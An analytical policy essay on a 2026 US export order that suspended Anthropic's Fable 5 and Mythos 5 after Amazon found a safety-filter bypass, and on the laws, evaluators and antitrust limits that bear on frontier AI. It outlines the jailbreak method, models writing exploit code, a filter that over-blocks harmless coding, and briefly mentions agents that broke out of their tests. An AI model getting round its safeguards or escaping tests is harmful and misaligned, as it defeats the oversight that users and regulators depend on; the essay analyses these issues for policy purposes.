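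The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get approval before offering Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered a Canadian engineer in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, while keeping its older models on sale.

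Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the order. Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security problems and deal with them, to tell the government when it saw malicious use, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with computing power to test them.

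### How dangerous the finding was

Anthropic objected from the first evening that the finding exposed nothing unique to Fable 5. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a program and fix its flaws. The company argued that if such a narrow bypass justified a recall, no vendor could release a new frontier model.

Anthropic's later tests support the objection. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker who wanted this help could have got it from models that stayed on sale throughout the suspension.

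Outside experts mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked what an ordinary defender would ask. She got the report from Anthropic, but had no obvious reason to play it down. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

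The government had more reason to worry about the bypass than about the flaws themselves. If one team could get round the filters within two days, someone else might reach the abilities that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the method, but did not give the basis for it. Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion.

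Even so, the order was a poor response to this finding. Security experts told the Financial Times, in an article The Irish Times also carried, that a fix would take weeks and might not prevent new bypasses. Anthropic reports that federal researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the filter over which Anthropic had just lost its product.

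The new filter blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but it also stopped more harmless coding and debugging. Customers press a vendor to loosen a filter when it blocks honest work, while officials press for a stricter one when they hear about attacks that get through. Neither kind of pressure reliably shows how strict the filter should be. In July, the filter interrupted programmers more often to block help that weaker models still gave freely.

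Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale to make such decisions less arbitrary. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

Amazon's method would score very low on the first point and probably fairly high on the third, because it required only simple prompts. The scale could keep a government from treating every bypass as an emergency. But the vendors are writing the scale themselves, after an episode in which one of them wanted a low score.

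### Amazon as investor, reseller and informant

GeekWire reported that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon resells Claude through its cloud and supplies chips on which Anthropic trains and runs its models, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. The shutdown also affected Amazon's cloud business, a spokesperson confirmed in a report carried by the Miami Herald.

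Most of Amazon's financial interests therefore favoured keeping Fable 5 on sale, especially with Anthropic about to sell shares. That makes Amazon's warning more credible than one from a company that only competes with Anthropic. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its view of the model. If so, Jassy did not report a business partner unprompted. It is unclear whether he expected the order.

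Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI, so its motives may have been mixed. The other companies that called are a bigger concern, because the public doesn't know who they were or what they said. A rival could gain a great deal from a private call that got the market's best model withdrawn for nearly three weeks.

An investor and reseller can still be a useful check. Amazon had the skill to test the model, early access to it and a business reason to want its faults fixed. But other partners have now seen what can happen when a company passes on a finding, and they may not share the next one. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might also discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

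### Customers approved by the government

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that was meant to work through cooperation. It disclaimed any authority to license models or require approval before release, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Companies could voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains. The National Security Agency would secretly test the models' cyber abilities, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

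Agencies had 60 days to decide which models were powerful enough to count, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The process therefore didn't exist yet when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in late June, so the government improvised one.

At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol to about 20 customers when it began on 26 June. OpenAI sent officials the customers' names and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI called its participation voluntary, but the government had just removed a competitor's model. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this arrangement the "long-term default" because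 it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the critical level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete one. The government therefore obtained a tighter limit than the framework required, and that limit lasted 13 days. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after sending technical staff to Washington and making what Altman called "many changes", according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*.

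In the spring, the administration approved 111 organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecoms company at the government's request. The Post reported that the additions damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out.

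A list of named customers reduces some risks, because officials can check who is on it. That also explains why Mythos 5, which had fewer filters, came back before Fable 5, which anyone could buy. But the government published no criteria for the lists and offered no appeal. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding, company by company, who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." A vendor that dislikes a decision, or a customer left off the list, can try to please the officials but can't point to a rule and show that it has complied.

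The June episodes also made it riskier for vendors to talk about danger. Altman implied, in his joke about the bomb shelter, that warnings help to sell a model. Sacks blamed the new scrutiny on Amodei for coming to Washington in April and announcing, as Sacks put it, that he had made a cyber weapon. A vendor that expects frank warnings to bring export controls has a reason to give fewer. The government would then lose one of its best sources of information.

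### What buyers learned about relying on one vendor

Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, written for executives who buy technology, said the immediate damage was limited because few businesses had come to depend on Fable 5 in its three days on sale. It warned that most contracts with AI vendors do not cover a government suspending the product, so a company might have no right to compensation or to another model of similar quality.

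The easiest backup is an older model from the same vendor, and Anthropic left Opus 4.8 running. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* argues that this is rarely enough for critical work. A bank that has tuned a long automated process to one model's behavior may get worse results from another, and may have to hand the work back to people. Gartner told clients to pay for backup options in advance and rank their processes by how badly losing the model would disrupt them.

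Greenberg Traurig pointed out that many companies' software switches automatically to a vendor's newest model, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without deciding to. If a future order required vendors to separate users by nationality instead of shutting everyone out, an American firm with a team in Bangalore would have to find every program through which that team uses the model.

Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, responded to the order by comparing AI to electricity and saying that infrastructure controlled by others can be unplugged. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, criticised the order, telling the Financial Times that it cut off allied governments when they were supposed to be using the model to strengthen their defences.

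Makers of open-weight models stood to benefit from the suspension, because nobody can switch off a model that a company runs on its own machines. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) described it as an opening for a Chinese rival. Yash Patel, head of the AI company Applied Compute, said he had heard more interest in using several models in the past month than in the whole previous year (李, 2026, *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*).

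American payment records show much less change. In Ramp's index, open-weight models still had a tiny share of spending in the autumn, and Anthropic had gained customers since April. Ramp doesn't cover businesses outside the United States, which had more reason to leave. Many American businesses already paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they may have felt they had a backup.

A company that has prepared to switch models in an hour in case of a government order can use the same preparation to leave a vendor whose filter it dislikes. If it adds an open-weight model as a backup, it also gains a tool with no vendor filter. The suspension was meant to strengthen a safeguard, but it probably added to the commercial pressure on every vendor's safeguards by prompting customers to make switching easier.

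### What the laws can compel

The table compares the main outside checks as they stood in early December 2026.

| Check | What it can compel | Can it keep a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A licence before any foreigner uses the model | Yes, as in June |
| Executive order of 2 June | Nothing, since early access is voluntary | No |
| California's SB 53, in force | A published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | No |
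| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | From 2028, a yearly independent audit | No |
| EU AI Act, in force | Access for the European Commission's own evaluations | Yes, within the EU |
| Bills in Congress | Evaluation under a new federal regulator | Yes, if one passes |
| Evaluators inside the companies | Nothing, since access is by agreement | No |

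Export controls are the strongest of these and the least suited to the job. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the June order was on "very shaky legal ground", because the legal powers it used were never designed for a model that people use over the internet. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of waiting for a court to decide. An order that a judge might later strike down still has most of its effect immediately if the company is losing customers every day.

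The state laws are much milder. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and it protects employees who report dangers. The duty to follow the framework gives some legal weight to promises that used to be purely voluntary, but each company still writes its own framework and can change it.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Fines under the RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns that much revenue in about eight minutes. The damage to its reputation from a public violation would probably cost it far more than the fine.

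Illinois goes further by requiring outside checks on vendors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's law as the first in any state to require annual audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own framework, which an outsider reading only published documents might never discover. But the audits don't begin until 2028, and a company that releases a new model every two or three months would release several between audits.

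The European Union can impose costs that a vendor would notice. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month. On Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone, the maximum would be:

0.03 × ($4.8 + $11.6 + $17.0 billion) ≈ $1.0 billion

That is about a thousand times New York's figure, but it might still not be enough by itself. Suppose a vendor could break a European rule and avoid a delay that would cost it $780 million, a tenth of what Anthropic earns in six weeks. For the fine to deter a vendor that cared only about money, the vendor would have to think the maximum penalty was at least 78% likely. Losing access to the European market is the more serious threat, because the loss would continue until the vendor complied.

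Nobody yet knows how willing the Commission will be to use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month over the agents that had broken out of their tests. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the act would apply to a model only once it was on sale, which would leave out much of the danger from internal use.

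Congress has been slower. In June the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws. The three main proposals of December would leave stronger state laws alone, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in what a vendor would have to do first:

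- Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

The liability rule would do most to correct the market failure in which vendors save money on safety while third parties bear the harm. It would cover an attack by an agent that broke into a hospital's computers on its own, but perhaps not the same attack by a thief who tricked a model into helping. An approval rule would make the government responsible for judging a risk before anyone is harmed. The regulator would need enough expertise to avoid repeating what happened in June, when one part of the Commerce Department removed a model that another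 part had reportedly approved.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026).

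METR soon used its freedom, estimating in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A vendor is unlikely to publish such criticism of itself, and someone without inside access could hardly have made it.

In the same assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a sound safety reason, and the redactions also protect trade secrets. Readers no longer have to rely on Anthropic's word alone, but they still have to trust METR's judgement that the evidence supports its conclusion.

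Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The timing doesn't prove that METR caused the announcement, but a company will find it harder to deny reaching a threshold when independent reviewers are reading its internal data.

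Evaluators also depend on AI companies' staff being willing to talk to them. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

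Embedded evaluators cannot fine a company or stop a release, but they can affect the company's incentives if customers, investors or regulators act on what they publish. Their reports would be far more valuable if a regulator had the power to block a model, and the evaluators would give that regulator the inside knowledge that officials lacked in June.

### When rivals agree to slow down

A joint slowdown would remove much of the disadvantage a careful vendor faces when it waits alone, but it may be illegal. US competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a pact to delay new models closely resembles manufacturers agreeing to hold back better products. Customers would wait longer for new models and might pay more for existing ones.

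Good intentions are a weak defence for competitors who agree to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. AI vendors could argue that the danger in their case is much larger, but they would still be asking a court for the same kind of exception.

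Each vendor can still decide alone to wait, as Anthropic did in November, and can announce the decision in the hope that others follow. The difficulty begins when competitors discuss the delay with each other, or make one company's delay conditional on another's. But a cautious vendor needs conditional promises, because it wants to know that its rivals will wait too.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers may have trouble proving this, because publicly supporting a slowdown is not the same as agreeing to carry it out, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models that month. But successful plaintiffs in such cases can recover three times their losses, so even a doubtful lawsuit gives company lawyers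 a reason to cancel a meeting about safety.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Both can be right, depending on the work. Vendors that share information about jailbreaks can each still sell whatever they like, so the scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google should be easier to defend than an agreement not to train larger models before a set date.

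Most of the competition experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance would show companies which talks the government was unlikely to challenge, but customers could still sue. An exemption would protect the companies better, but it could also let the largest vendors agree on rules that keep smaller ones out. People who think restrictions serve the vendor would expect that outcome.

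A law requiring every vendor to wait avoids the problem, because the companies don't have to agree. Amodei's proposal for a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model in capabilities research would work this way. Until such a law passes, a pact would also be hard to enforce, because each company would gain by breaking it quietly and can train a model for months before anyone outside notices.
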